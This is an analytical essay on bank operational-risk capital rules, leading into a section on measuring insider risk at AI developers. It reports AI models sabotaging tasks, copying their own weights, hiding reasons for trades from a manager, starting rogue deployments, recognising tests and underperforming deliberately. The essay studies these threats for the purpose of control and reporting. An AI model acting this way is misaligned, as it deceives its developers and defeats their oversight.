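Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls Lower Risk*, give some support to the idea that risk managers' standing matters. They scored the strength and independence of risk management at the 74 largest listed American banking groups, based on how it was organised. Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the private mortgage securities that did so much damage in the crisis. But these banks had built their risk departments before Basel II applied in the United States, so a bank could give its risk managers authority without the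 operational risk charge. The study also concerns risk in general, and a risk manager who can stop the purchase of a mortgage security may still be unaware of a fictitious futures trade.

UBS's operational risk department had enough standing to look for rogue traders across the bank and to report to the regulator. It identified the ETF business as needing a closer look, but in December 2010 it decided that an audit by others would be sufficient.

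## From internal models to a standard formula, 2014 to 2026

During and after the financial crisis, operational losses became larger and more frequent. Yet the capital that banks had to hold under the two simpler Basel II approaches stayed level or fell, because both approaches depended on gross income, which tends to drop in a bad year. In October 2014 the Basel Committee proposed to replace them with a single approach that would use the business indicator, a new measure of a bank's size and activity.

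The proposal also dropped the division into eight business lines. The Committee had found that operational risk varied significantly with a bank's size but not with its mix of business lines. Calomiris and Herring had warned of this in 2002, before the Committee settled on its factors of 12, 15 and 18 per cent.

The 2014 proposal left banks' own models alone. Seventeen months later the Committee proposed to abolish them too.

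### Why the Committee gave up on models

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) gives two reasons for ending the AMA. The models were too complex, and banks built them so differently that nobody could properly compare the results. The Committee thought this had "eroded confidence" in banks' capital ratios.

Operational risk's share of risk-weighted assets varied widely among eight large American banks in mid-2014. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) put it at 16 per cent at Goldman Sachs and 26 per cent at Morgan Stanley, a close rival. Among custody banks, which hold securities for clients, it was 32 per cent at State Street and 24 per cent at both BNY Mellon and Northern Trust. These shares also depend on credit and market risk, so differences between the banks' models may not explain the whole gap. The median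 for the eight banks was 24 per cent, almost twice the 2012 average of 13 per cent for sixteen European, Australian and Canadian banks. Ames and his co-authors thought the likelier explanation was that American regulators had approved more conservative models, not that American banks ran twice the risk.

Two of the three worked for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, and the third, a Harvard law professor, advised State Street, the bank with the highest share. They had an interest in lower charges, but their main example came from an American bank's actual losses. For one category of loss, several versions of the same curve fitted the data about equally well, but one implied capital of $500 million, another $1 billion and a third $5 billion.

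A bank's capital charge could also jump because of another bank's loss. Several banks had paid large fines for manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and those fines entered the industry's pooled data without names or descriptions. A bank that had never helped set LIBOR might suspect that a huge new loss in the pool was irrelevant to its own business, but it could seldom prove this to a regulator. American regulators' fines and penalties on financial institutions rose from $31.3 billion in 2012 to $61.7 billion in 2014.

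American regulators required the largest banks to use internal models, but distrusted managers' scenarios and assessments of controls, which a bank could skew to lower its capital requirement. According to Ames and colleagues, bankers widely believed that regulators would let this evidence raise the capital charge but never lower it. Ames and colleagues also knew of no American bank that had won a reduction for insurance. A bank that repaired a control after a large loss therefore faced a higher charge because of the loss and got no credit for the repair.

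They suggested keeping the models but restricting them. Regulators could fix the number that determines how heavy the tail is, or have banks estimate a less extreme quantile, such as 95 per cent, and multiply it by a set factor. They also wanted better controls and insurance to reduce the charge. They wrote that the methods should be simpler and more stable until people understood operational risk better.

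### The defence of the models

Peters, Shevchenko and two other academics (2016) gave the fullest defence of the AMA in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*. Peters and Shevchenko had already written at length on how to build such models. The four accepted that the simple approaches had failed and that banks' models were hard to compare. They proposed standardising the models, and called the Committee's formula "overly simplified".

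Critics of the standard formula had three main objections. It dropped two kinds of information that the AMA had required, scenarios and data from other banks. It treated all banks as if their losses followed one pattern, whatever their country or business. And it would make capital less stable, although stability was one of its aims.

To test stability, they simulated 1,000 years of losses for a small, a medium and a large bank. Each bank had about 1,000 losses a year, 1 per cent of them drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. The banks' business and risks stayed the same, yet the required capital could more than double from one year to the next. Two banks with identical risks could also, by chance, face charges that differed by a factor of more than two.

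The test was rather unfair to the formula. All three imaginary banks had a business indicator of €2 billion, but the large one lost about €1 billion in an average year, and few banks could survive losing half their business indicator every year. The result for the small bank, which lost tens of millions of euros in an average year, is more realistic.

Peters and colleagues also pointed out that the formula itself came from a model. For the 2014 proposal, the Committee had fitted four kinds of curve to losses from many banks, estimated each bank's 99.9 per cent annual loss, and looked for the combination of accounting figures that best matched the estimates. The 2016 formula built on that work. The Committee still had to estimate rare losses, but it did so once for all banks, with more data than any one bank had.

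The argument for keeping the AMA is also incomplete, because although standardised models would have made banks' results easier to compare, they would not have provided the million or so losses that Shevchenko and Peters themselves had calculated a bank might need.

The magazine article *Don't let the SMA kill op risk modelling* makes a narrower case. It agrees that the new formula was simplistic and purely backward-looking, and that regulators had applied the AMA unevenly, but it distinguishes holding capital against operational risk from the particular method that had failed. The distinction is fair, and the Committee also acted on it by abolishing the models but keeping the capital charge.

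### The formula of December 2017

The Committee published the final formula in December 2017, and its international standard took effect in January 2023. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* gives the current text. The charge has two parts:

charge = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator adds up three-year averages of a bank's income from interest, leases and dividends, its income or expenses from fees and other services, and its trading results. Trading losses count as positive amounts, so a €2 billion loss in a year raises a bank's measured risk as much as a €2 billion gain. Under the old approaches, such a loss lowered the bank's measured risk.

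The bank applies a rate to each band of the indicator, as with income tax: 12 per cent up to €1 billion, 15 per cent from €1 billion to €30 billion, and 18 per cent above that. For a large bank with an indicator of €20 billion, the business indicator component (BIC) is:

(12% × 1) + (15% × 19) = €2.97 billion

Under the Basic Indicator Approach of 2004, a bank with gross income of €20 billion needed €3.0 billion of capital for operational risk, or 15 per cent. The new rates for a bank of this size are close to that, although they apply to the business indicator, which is a different measure from gross income.

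The multiplier then adjusts this amount for the bank's own record. The bank averages its annual operational losses over ten years and multiplies the average by 15 to get the loss component (LC). The multiplier is:

ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. When LC equals BIC, the expression in brackets equals e, so the multiplier is 1. Higher losses raise the multiplier, but each further equal increase in losses adds less.

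Suppose the bank loses an average of €200 million a year. Its loss component is €3.0 billion, so the multiplier is about 1.0. The bank then discovers a rogue trading loss of €4.9 billion, the amount Kerviel cost Société Générale. Its ten-year average annual loss rises to €690 million and its loss component to €10.35 billion. The table assumes the loss does not change the business indicator.

| Losses over ten years | Average annual loss | Multiplier | Charge | Charge with the multiplier fixed at 1 |
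|---|---|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 0 | 0.54 | €1.61 billion | €2.97 billion |
| €100 million a year | €100 million | 0.83 | €2.47 billion | €2.97 billion |
| €200 million a year | €200 million | 1.00 | €2.98 billion | €2.97 billion |
| The same, plus one loss of €4.9 billion | €690 million | 1.49 | €4.42 billion | €2.97 billion |
| The same, plus two losses of €4.9 billion | €1,180 million | 1.77 | €5.27 billion | €2.97 billion |

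The capital requirement rises only after the bank has taken the loss. It is €2.98 billion while the trader is still hiding the loss and €1.44 billion higher afterwards. A bank that held exactly the minimum would then have to find about €6.3 billion to replace what it had lost and meet the new requirement. Ten years later the loss drops out of the average and the requirement falls again, whether or not the bank has fixed the control that failed.

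The prospect of a higher charge gives the bank one more reason to prevent such a loss, but the loss is more than three times as large as the increase. The multiplier also offers a modest reward for reducing everyday losses. If better processing halves the bank's losses to €100 million a year, the charge eventually falls by about €0.5 billion. It falls by only about €45 million in the first year, because the average still includes nine years of the old losses. Separating trading from settlement does not lower the charge unless the bank had been losing money because the two were combined.

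The final version was milder than the draft that Peters and his colleagues tested. In the 2016 draft, the rates rose in five bands from 11 to 29 per cent, and each euro of a loss above €100 million counted 19 times in the loss component. If the example bank's ordinary losses were all below €10 million, its charge under the draft would have started at €2.96 billion and doubled to €5.91 billion after the rogue trading loss. Under the final formula it rises by about half, and only a loss of more than €15 billion would double it. The Committee had largely met the complaint about instability, but the charge became less responsive to large losses.

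### Do past losses predict future ones?

The multiplier makes sense only if a bank that has lost a lot is likely to lose a lot again. Bankers had long objected that, after a loss, a bank usually fixes the control that failed. In *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (2016), Curti and Migueis tested whether past losses predict future ones, using a statistical method that estimates the size of the worst outcomes rather than the average. Past losses helped to predict a bank's exposure to very large losses, and the number of past losses was particularly informative.

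A later paper by the same economists, *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk* (2023), found that past losses remained informative after allowing for a wide range of a bank's financial characteristics. Curti and Migueis suggest that past losses reflect things that are hard to measure directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its attitude to risk. In the journal version, they report that the result holds for every event type, including internal fraud.

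This is the best evidence for the multiplier. If the explanation is right, a charge that rises with past losses falls more heavily on badly controlled banks, which a charge on income alone cannot do. But the economists proposed the explanation without measuring it, and a bank may have more losses than its rivals because it chose a riskier business.

The multiplier also uses past losses differently from the method that worked best in the 2016 study. If one bank has 2,000 losses of €100,000 a year and another of the same size has two of €100 million, both lose €200 million a year and get the same multiplier, although the first has failures a thousand times as often. A single enormous fraud can raise the multiplier far more than a steady stream of small failures, even though it adds only one to the number of losses.

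Predictions based on past losses can use only the losses a bank has recorded. Barings had no large recorded loss in January 1995 that would have raised its multiplier.

### Who uses loss history

The Committee allowed each country's supervisors to fix the multiplier at 1 for all their banks. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* shows which of them have done so. The table adds the American proposal of March 2026.

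| Jurisdiction | Start | Does a bank's loss history change its charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | No |
| Canada | February 2023 | Yes |
| Singapore | July 2024 | Yes |
| European Union | January 2025 | No |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |
| India | No date set | Yes |
| United States | Not final | No multiplier proposed |

After the rogue trading loss, the bank in the example would need €2.97 billion of capital if it were based in Paris and €4.42 billion if it were based in Zurich. The Committee had abolished internal models partly because they produced different requirements for similar banks, and its national option has brought back some of that difference. UBS is now subject to the multiplier in Switzerland, but Adoboli's 2011 losses were already outside the ten-year window when the rule took effect.

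In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that now supervises banks, gave several reasons for leaving loss history out. It considered rare, very large losses too varied to predict one another well. It also noted that a loss from nine years ago counts as much as last year's, although the bank may have changed its business since then. And because the multiplier rises more slowly as losses grow, the authority preferred to address very large losses through its own reviews of individual banks. The table shows this slower rise, with the first loss of €4.9 billion adding €1.44 billion to the charge and the second adding only €0.84 billion.

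These objections are compatible with what Curti and Migueis found. Frequent failures may be good evidence about a bank's controls even if one giant loss does little to predict the next. A supervisor who accepted both points could have used the number of losses instead of dropping the loss record from the calculation, but the Basel standard does not offer that option.

### The American rule

American regulators have taken the longest to decide. They first proposed adopting the new Basel rules in July 2023. Together, the changes would have raised the highest-quality capital required of affected banks by an estimated 16 per cent. A revised plan in September 2024 cut the estimate to 9 per cent for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). That plan also removed the adjustment for a bank's loss history.

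A third proposal followed in March 2026. It also has no multiplier, and it counts operational losses within the business indicator. If the example bank's whole €4.9 billion loss entered a three-year average at the Basel rate of 15 per cent, its charge would rise by about €0.25 billion for three years, compared with €1.44 billion for ten years under the multiplier.

Under the proposal, large banks in the lower two of American regulators' four categories could opt out of the regime, Clancy (2026) reported in *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges*. The American businesses of some foreign banks would benefit. Daiwa's loss arose in such a business, though a capital charge on the New York branch would not have revealed it.

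On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rule by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). Until a new rule takes effect, the largest American banks are still formally required to use internal models, more than ten years after the Committee proposed abolishing them.

Travis Hill chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and is one of the agencies writing the rule. He doubts that a formula can measure operational risk at all. There is plenty of evidence for his view in the earlier attempts, from the 20 per cent figure of 2001 to the abandoned models.

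A capital charge can be useful even if it measures risk poorly, because capital absorbs losses whether or not anyone predicted them. A formula based on published accounts also gives a bank less room to influence its charge than an internal model does. With the multiplier fixed at 1, the charge is close to the open add-on that Goodhart preferred.

Hill's doubt is a stronger argument against the hope that the charge would improve control. If the formula sets the same charge for a well-run bank and a badly run one of the same size, it gives neither bank a reason to improve its controls.

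### Records, principles and examiners

Banks must still keep the loss records that the AMA made valuable. Under the Basel standard, a bank with a business indicator above €1 billion needs ten years of data on losses of €20,000 or more, including their dates and causes, with more detail on the causes of larger losses. Even where supervisors fix the multiplier at 1, banks must publish information about their losses. The American plan of 2024 would also have required banks to record descriptions of losses above $20,000, even though a multiplier no longer tied the charge to those losses.

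The standard closes one gap that Leeson used by requiring banks to include losses that they have temporarily placed in suspense accounts and not yet deducted from profit. Account 88888 was a similar error account, so the rule would have covered it, but only once someone other than Leeson knew what it contained.

A bank that fails the data requirements must use a multiplier of at least 1. This penalizes a bank with few losses, but a bank with a true multiplier of 1.49 would reduce its capital requirement by €1.45 billion by keeping bad records. The Committee therefore lets supervisors impose a higher multiplier and requires the bank to disclose publicly that it has excluded its loss data. Under the AMA, insurance could reduce the charge before any loss occurred, but now it helps only after the insurer has paid, by reducing the loss that enters the average.

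In March 2021 the Basel Committee revised its principles for managing operational risk and added one on information and communication technology. The revised principles still call for segregation of duties, but they don't change the capital charge, so a bank's reason to follow them has to come from its own managers or its supervisor.

Supervisors can still demand more capital or a specific repair under the second pillar, and the British authority relies on this power instead of the multiplier. In the United States, supervision is becoming narrower. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reported in August that the two regulators had told examiners to focus on material financial risks. An examiner who found a trader settling his own trades could reasonably call that a material financial risk, given what happened at Barings, but another might see it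 as a procedural fault that had not yet cost the bank anything. The trader's two jobs would not affect the capital charge under the proposed American formula, so the bank would face a regulatory penalty before a loss only if the examiner took the first view.

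## Attempts to measure insider risk at AI developers, 2024 to 2026

AI developers face a version of the problem that banks had with Leeson, because a trusted insider can do them rare but enormous damage. The insider may be an employee who steals model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, or who passes research secrets to a rival or a foreign state. It may also be an AI model that misuses the access its developer gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to an outside computer. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person or AI system that an organisation has trusted with access and that betrays this trust by acting in ways that could do harm.

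Weights are attractive to thieves because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than a cent per word.

Models get their access because developers use them for coding and research, often before announcing them publicly. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for six weeks when it announced the model in April 2026.

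Since 2024, researchers have tried to assess these risks by grading developers' defences, collecting indicators of danger, and asking experts for probabilities.

### Grading the defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. It asked the experts how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class.

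| Level | Attackers to stop | Attackers' budget for the operation | One of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 | A log of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Approval of sensitive access by several people |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
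| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The budgets describe outside attackers. An insider usually has much less money and expertise but already has access, and RAND put insiders in the third class because stopping them takes an investment comparable to stopping the outside attackers in that class. RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, although it considers them one of the biggest risks for a developer at that level.

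The measures at SL3 resemble segregation of duties. No employee can approve sensitive access alone, and authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND also recommends giving fewer people access. Some of its experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

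Unlike Basel II's simpler formulas, the levels reward better control, so a developer that starts requiring a second approval moves closer to SL3. But a developer may meet a level only on paper, as Daiwa did with segregation of duties. To guard against this, RAND recommends that an elite outside team test the defences, including against insiders. The levels are guidance rather than a compliance regime, however, so no developer has to run the test.

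RAND scored each method of attack from 1 to 5 to show roughly how likely a single attempt was to succeed against an ordinary technology company with SL1 defences. A score of 3 does not mean a 60 per cent chance, a security level is not a probability, and RAND did not estimate how many attempts there would be. The experts agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but their opinions on bribery, extortion and similar methods varied widely. They agreed more easily on which measures belonged in each level than on which measures contributed most to security. Banks had the same trouble linking their control indicators to losses.

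*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the levels to research secrets such as new training methods. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a developer can watch for a large transfer or slow it down, but a valuable training method may fit into a few sentences that an employee could repeat in conversation. With the help of 20 experts, the RAND team listed 44 ways to obtain such secrets. Six were new, including approaches to former employees and conversations designed to draw out information. The team's main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people understand a whole method. This protects against theft but makes it harder for researchers to help one another.

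### Means, motive and opportunity

In April 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a template for assessing both kinds of insider. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) ask developers for evidence on whether a model or employee could cause serious harm, is inclined to, and would have the opportunity. The table lists some of the indicators beside comparable facts about Leeson.

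| | AI model | Employee | Leeson at Barings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Scores on tests of research and hacking skill | Extra harm a person could do with the internal model, compared with public ones | Could have entries in the settlement system altered |
| **Motive** | Behaviour when nobody seems to be watching | Vetting procedures and records of security violations | Losses to hide and a bonus to earn |
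| **Opportunity** | Permissions, monitoring and tests of the safeguards | Number of people with each level of access | Ran both trading and settlement |

Barings' managers knew about the last cell in August 1994, six months before the collapse, and they had proposed the bonus themselves. An indicator report would have given a regulator this evidence without anyone having to estimate a loss.

Delaney and colleagues also want developers to report minor misbehaviour, such as a model attempting something unauthorised, and deliberately set a low threshold for reporting. Bank loss databases left out such near misses. Serious misbehaviour by another company's model also counts as evidence, much as banks used one another's loss data. The template does not combine the indicators into a score, and Delaney and colleagues consider "false precision" worse than acknowledged uncertainty.

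The evidence about employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of vetting and monitoring could help a thief. This is sensible, but outside researchers would then have much less to study about employees than about models.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, applied the same three headings to AI models in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether the models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against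 efforts to find and stop it.

This is a serious finding, but METR did not attach a probability or a cost to it. A bank supervisor would also want to know which of the four companies was most at risk. METR chose not to invite such comparisons, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models should be treated as insiders. The memorandum, written mostly by staff of Apollo Research, covers American government agencies and contractors. It describes an insider as having authorised access and taking actions that can damage national security. AI models are now used on classified networks, and in experiments they have leaked information, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves. Yet most official insider programmes cover only "a person" or "personnel". The memorandum gives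 no figures, but it recommends testing models in the settings where they will be used, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls in case both fail.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is a reasonable argument for extending the programmes to models, but it is too strong to guide measurement, because a developer can examine a model in ways that it cannot examine an employee. Martin and Mercer are more careful and stress the "profound differences" between models and people, though they find that some ways of describing human insiders also suit models. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), an earlier version of their article, classifies both by how deliberate the harm is, whether an outsider directs it, how well the insider conceals it, when the insider turns harmful, and how much access the insider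 has.

Most known human insiders turned harmful after joining, so vetting applicants would not have caught them. Martin and Mercer also warn that many personnel security practices rest on limited evidence. An AI developer that copies these practices is using methods that nobody has tested well on people.

### Probabilities from experts

Some researchers have quantified AI risks, mainly for cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports experts' estimates of how likely a cybercrime group was to develop and deploy malware successfully. The baseline without AI was 25 per cent, and the study suggests that the models then available might raise the likelihood of success by 5 to 10 per cent. Those models included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have since been replaced by much more capable ones.

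The nine models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) come closest to the banks' loss distribution approach. They break the risk into parts that, in simplified form, multiply together:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Experts estimated how AI would change each part, then revised their answers after seeing those of others. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to build the most powerful kind of exploit, the extra damage from data-destroying worms could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year.

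All three studies concern outside attackers. None estimates how likely an employee is to steal a developer's weights or a model is to sabotage the developer's research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) as a quantitative study of the impact of stolen research secrets, but chose not to attempt such estimates themselves.

The same arithmetic could apply to employees. Suppose 100 people can reach the weights, each has a one in 1,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year, and half of the attempts succeed. The yearly chance of a theft is then about 5 per cent. If each person's chance of trying is one in 10,000, it is about 0.5 per cent. No head of security can tell these two workforces apart, just as no bank manager could tell a fraud expected once in 40 years from one expected once in 60. But in either case, cutting the group from 100 people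 to 20 reduces the risk by about four-fifths. This calculation is a poor guide to how much capital a developer should hold, but it gives a clear reason to restrict access.

### What counts as an event

Once banks had agreed on categories that separated fraud from honest mistakes, they could count their losses. Researchers who study AI insiders have not agreed on whether mistakes count as insider risk. If a model deleted a research database because it misunderstood an instruction, Pistillo and colleagues would count this as insider risk, because an insider can do harm unwittingly. Delaney and colleagues leave such errors out of their template.

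The known cases involving employees are few and varied. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists criminal charges over secrets from Google, apparently against the same person, so a tally drawn from both reports could count one theft twice. The TrojAI report also cites a Chinese news report that an intern sabotaged a model's training by altering code.

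Two further cases became public in October 2026. Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that the FBI had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights or source code. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* that the company also alleged a former employee had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple. Both cases might be included in a database of insider events, but not in one limited to weight thefts.

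Even the theft of model weights is hard to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. Yet RAND had already counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Both can be true if passing on legitimately received weights counts as a leak rather than a theft. A loss database would need a rule for separating the two, as banks needed one for separating fraud from bad loans.

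Martin and Mercer found few publicised insider cases involving AI models in 2025, and thought this unsurprising because nobody was actively looking. One of their examples is an experiment in which a model acting as a stock trader used an inside tip, despite knowing that its company disapproved, and hid the reason for the trade from its manager. The researchers had staged the experiment and no money was at stake, but it resembles a small rogue trading case. Martin and Mercer also point out that one can explain the model's behaviour without assuming it intended to deceive as a person would. Pistillo and colleagues also mention occasional anomalous behaviour outside the laboratory.

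Undiscovered cases are a bigger worry than the shortage of known ones. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. A bank must eventually cover a rogue trader's losses in cash, as Barings had to when the margin calls came, whereas someone can copy a developer's weights without removing the originals or affecting its accounts.

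### What a theft costs

That also makes the loss hard to price. The $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would not be the loss from its theft, because OpenAI would still have a working model. The developer might lose customers to a cheaper copy, while the public might suffer cyberattacks by people who had removed the model's safeguards. Bank capital was meant to absorb losses in the bank's own accounts, but most of the harm from stolen weights could fall on outsiders and never appear in the developer's accounts.

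Research secrets are even harder to price. Their value depends on who gets them, since a training method is of little direct use to someone without the computers and engineers to apply it. A secret also gives a developer an advantage only until somebody else has the same idea, which can take weeks or years.

Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes $100 million of computing today would take $12.5 million in two years, even if the price of computing stayed the same. Basel rules require banks to use ten years of loss data. Over that period, the same rate would cut the cost by a factor of about 33,000, so a developer could learn almost nothing about the price of a secret stolen today from one stolen a decade ago.

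The danger is also changing quickly. Leeson in 1995 and Adoboli in 2011 both hid bets on share indices behind false records, so a bank could learn from a case 16 years old. METR studied one month in early 2026, expected that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late that year. Delaney and colleagues want a new assessment whenever a developer's models become significantly riskier, and at least a brief report every three months.

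### Twenty-five years without a theft

Suppose, despite all this, that everyone agrees on what a theft of weights is, and that five developers have each gone five years without one. Together they have a clean record of 25 developer-years. If the chance of a theft in each of those years is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)²⁵. The highest rate that would still produce such a record one time in twenty is:

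p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%

The record therefore rules out only theft rates above about 11 per cent a year per developer, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, there would be a 45 per cent chance each year of at least one theft across the five developers. The table shows how the limit changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Highest yearly rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| No thefts in 25 developer-years | 11% |
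| One disputed case counts as a theft | 18% |
| Half of all thefts never come to light | 23% |
| Every theft takes three years to discover | 26% |

The last row includes only the first two years at each developer, because a theft that stays secret for three years would not yet be known if it happened later. Three years is not an extreme assumption, since Adoboli hid his trades for almost that long and Iguchi hid his losses for about twelve years.

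The developers would need about 3,000 event-free company-years to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the one-in-a-thousand standard that Basel II applied to a bank's yearly losses. That would take five companies 600 years, compared with about 25 for the 119 banks in the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, so an event-free year with a weak AI model counts as much as one with a model that can do a researcher's job. It covers only how often thefts happen, whereas the banks' risk models had failed mainly at estimating how large a loss could be.

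### Testing the insider

When the insider is a model, a developer has a great advantage over a bank because it can repeat the same test thousands of times. It can copy the model, place each copy in a situation where misconduct seems possible and unobserved, and count how often misconduct occurs. Barings had no such way to measure how often Leeson would hide a loss. The developer can also keep the model unchanged during the tests and read its written reasoning, which no bank could do with a trader. Running 3,000 trials might take a day, while waiting for that many thefts would take centuries.

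If the model behaves well in all 3,000 tests, the same formula gives a misconduct rate below 0.1 per cent per task. That is a real measurement, but it is not an annual rate, and a model that performs a million sensitive tasks a year could still misbehave in up to 1,000 of them. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. Copies of the model also share the same faults, so a weakness that the tests missed could appear in every copy, whereas a bank can infer little about one trader from another's dishonesty.

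The bigger difficulty is that the calculation only works if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. Delaney and colleagues warn that a model may recognise that it is being tested, deliberately underperform to hide what it can do, or behave well during evaluation and pursue other goals afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues point out that tests can also overstate the danger, since a model that misbehaves in an artificial test may not do so in use.

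If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, only 300 of the 3,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves at work, and the upper limit on its rate of misconduct rises from 0.1 to about 1 per cent per task. If it recognises every test, even three million clean results provide no such evidence. Daiwa's managers similarly hid their trading room from American examiners in 1992.

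Developers can look for signs of this by reading a model's reasoning or studying its internal workings. But the written reasoning is less reliable evidence if training has taught the model to make it look acceptable. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic accidentally trained several models, including Mythos Preview, in a way that risked this, and was unsure how much it had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

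Delaney and colleagues expect evidence about motive to become the most important kind. Arguments that a model is too weak to do serious harm will fail as models improve, and developers keep giving them more access. Skill and access are fairly easy to test or count, but a model that recognises tests could mislead its developer most about its motive.

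## Incident reports, outside examiners and insurance for AI developers, 2025 to 2026

Twenty-five developer-years without a theft is too little data to set a sensible capital charge. Lawmakers and AI companies have so far copied other parts of bank regulation, mainly incident records, examiners who work inside the firm and standards for internal control. Neither California's law on advanced AI nor the European Union's code of practice requires developers to hold capital or buy insurance against the theft of their model weights.

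### What developers must report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that train frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines frontier models by the very large amount of computing used to train them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A California Assembly committee says that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

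Under SB 53, a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law is less strict about deception by employees. If an engineer sold the model's weights to a foreign state, the developer would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt and the developer connected the injury to the theft. Under a similar rule for banks, a rogue trading loss would count only once a depositor had lost money, which would exclude the losses at Barings and Daiwa.

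Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, writes that only large developers have this duty, but the legislature's analysis applies it to any frontier developer.

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The code is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways. The Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

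The code treats the theft of weights as a serious security breach, whether a person takes them or the model copies itself out, and the company must report it within five days even if nobody is injured. Deadlines for other incidents range from two to 15 days, depending on severity. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the report must describe the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. The company then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the matter.

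| Event | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| An employee copies the weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A thief uses the weights in an attack that injures someone | Report | Report |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring at work | Report, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Report only if serious harm or a security breach follows |
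| An employee tells a rival about a secret training method | No report | Probably no report |

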